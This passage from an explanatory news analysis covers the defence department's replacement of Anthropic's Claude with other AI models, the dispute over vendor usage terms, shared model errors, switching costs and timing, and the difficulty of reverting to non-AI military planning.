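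However, Hegseth's complaint was partly that a vendor should not have a veto. The two companies may differ on that, depending largely on who decides whether a particular use breaks the rules. Michael also made a wider complaint in November, that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. But according to the California court, Anthropic had agreed to drop most restrictions and was defending only two. If Michael described the terms correctly, the replacements could share much less of the fault that the department found with Anthropic.

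Nobody has published a comparison of the models' errors on military intelligence. Kim and colleagues found that models from different companies often make the same mistakes, so the department should not assume that a new supplier's model would avoid Claude's. Different mistakes would also be a problem. Kahn, who studies how people come to trust machines too much, worries that analysts who have learned to look for Claude's errors will at first miss its replacement's. If the benefits office chose an agent with a low shared fault, its caseworkers would also have to learn to recognise new errors.

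### Cost and time

The department has not published the cost of replacing Claude. Anthropic's contract capped payments for the service at $200 million, which does not indicate the cost of leaving. The known costs include rebuilding software, certifying systems, losing agents and doing some work by hand. Nobody can calculate the department's tolerated shortfall without a total for these costs and values for Claude and its replacements.

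Contractors that had avoided relying on one model expected less trouble. Lockheed Martin, for example, said in March that it foresaw "minimal impacts" because no part of its work depended on a single language model supplier. The company was trying to reassure its customers and investors, but its explanation is plausible.

The time the switch took is better documented. The department announced that it had stopped using Claude 220 days after Trump's order and 39 days after his six-month deadline. The BBC could not establish why it was late. The switch was still much faster than the 12 to 18 months Saunders estimated. Perhaps he was too pessimistic, or perhaps officials hurried the approvals because the President had given the order in public. An organisation without such pressure might take longer, which would leave it less time to recover the cost of switching.

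### Replacing Claude without giving up AI

The department replaced Claude with other AI models, so its success is almost no evidence of whether it could do the same work without AI. The only public sign that people took over the work is the report about Excel, and the official who mentioned it called the shift wasteful.

Sankar's description of military planning suggests how hard it would be to go back to working without AI. He said that planning 1,000 strikes for one day once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it in four hours with AI. He sells the software, so he may have chosen a flattering comparison. But if he is roughly right, producing such a plan every day by the old method would take 14 teams, or 700 planners, and each plan would rest on intelligence up to two weeks old, which adding more planners would not fix.

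The military could instead carry out fewer strikes, much as a benefits office without its agent might pay only renewals at first. Commanders' willingness to accept a slower campaign would depend partly on whether the enemy also used AI. An army might be unable to give up AI while its enemy kept using it, just as a payroll firm might be unable to give up agents while all its rivals used them.

Some officials are making AI harder to give up. One told Vincent that staff must run each piece of work through AI at least once before bringing it into the office. The rule is meant to make them learn to use AI, but they may get less practice working without it. Davies let a unit keep Claude if it had no viable alternative, and in most cases the alternative was presumably another model. If a court or a president ordered the department to remove every model in 180 days, the alternatives would be people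 and older software, and nobody has published a test of whether those could do the work.
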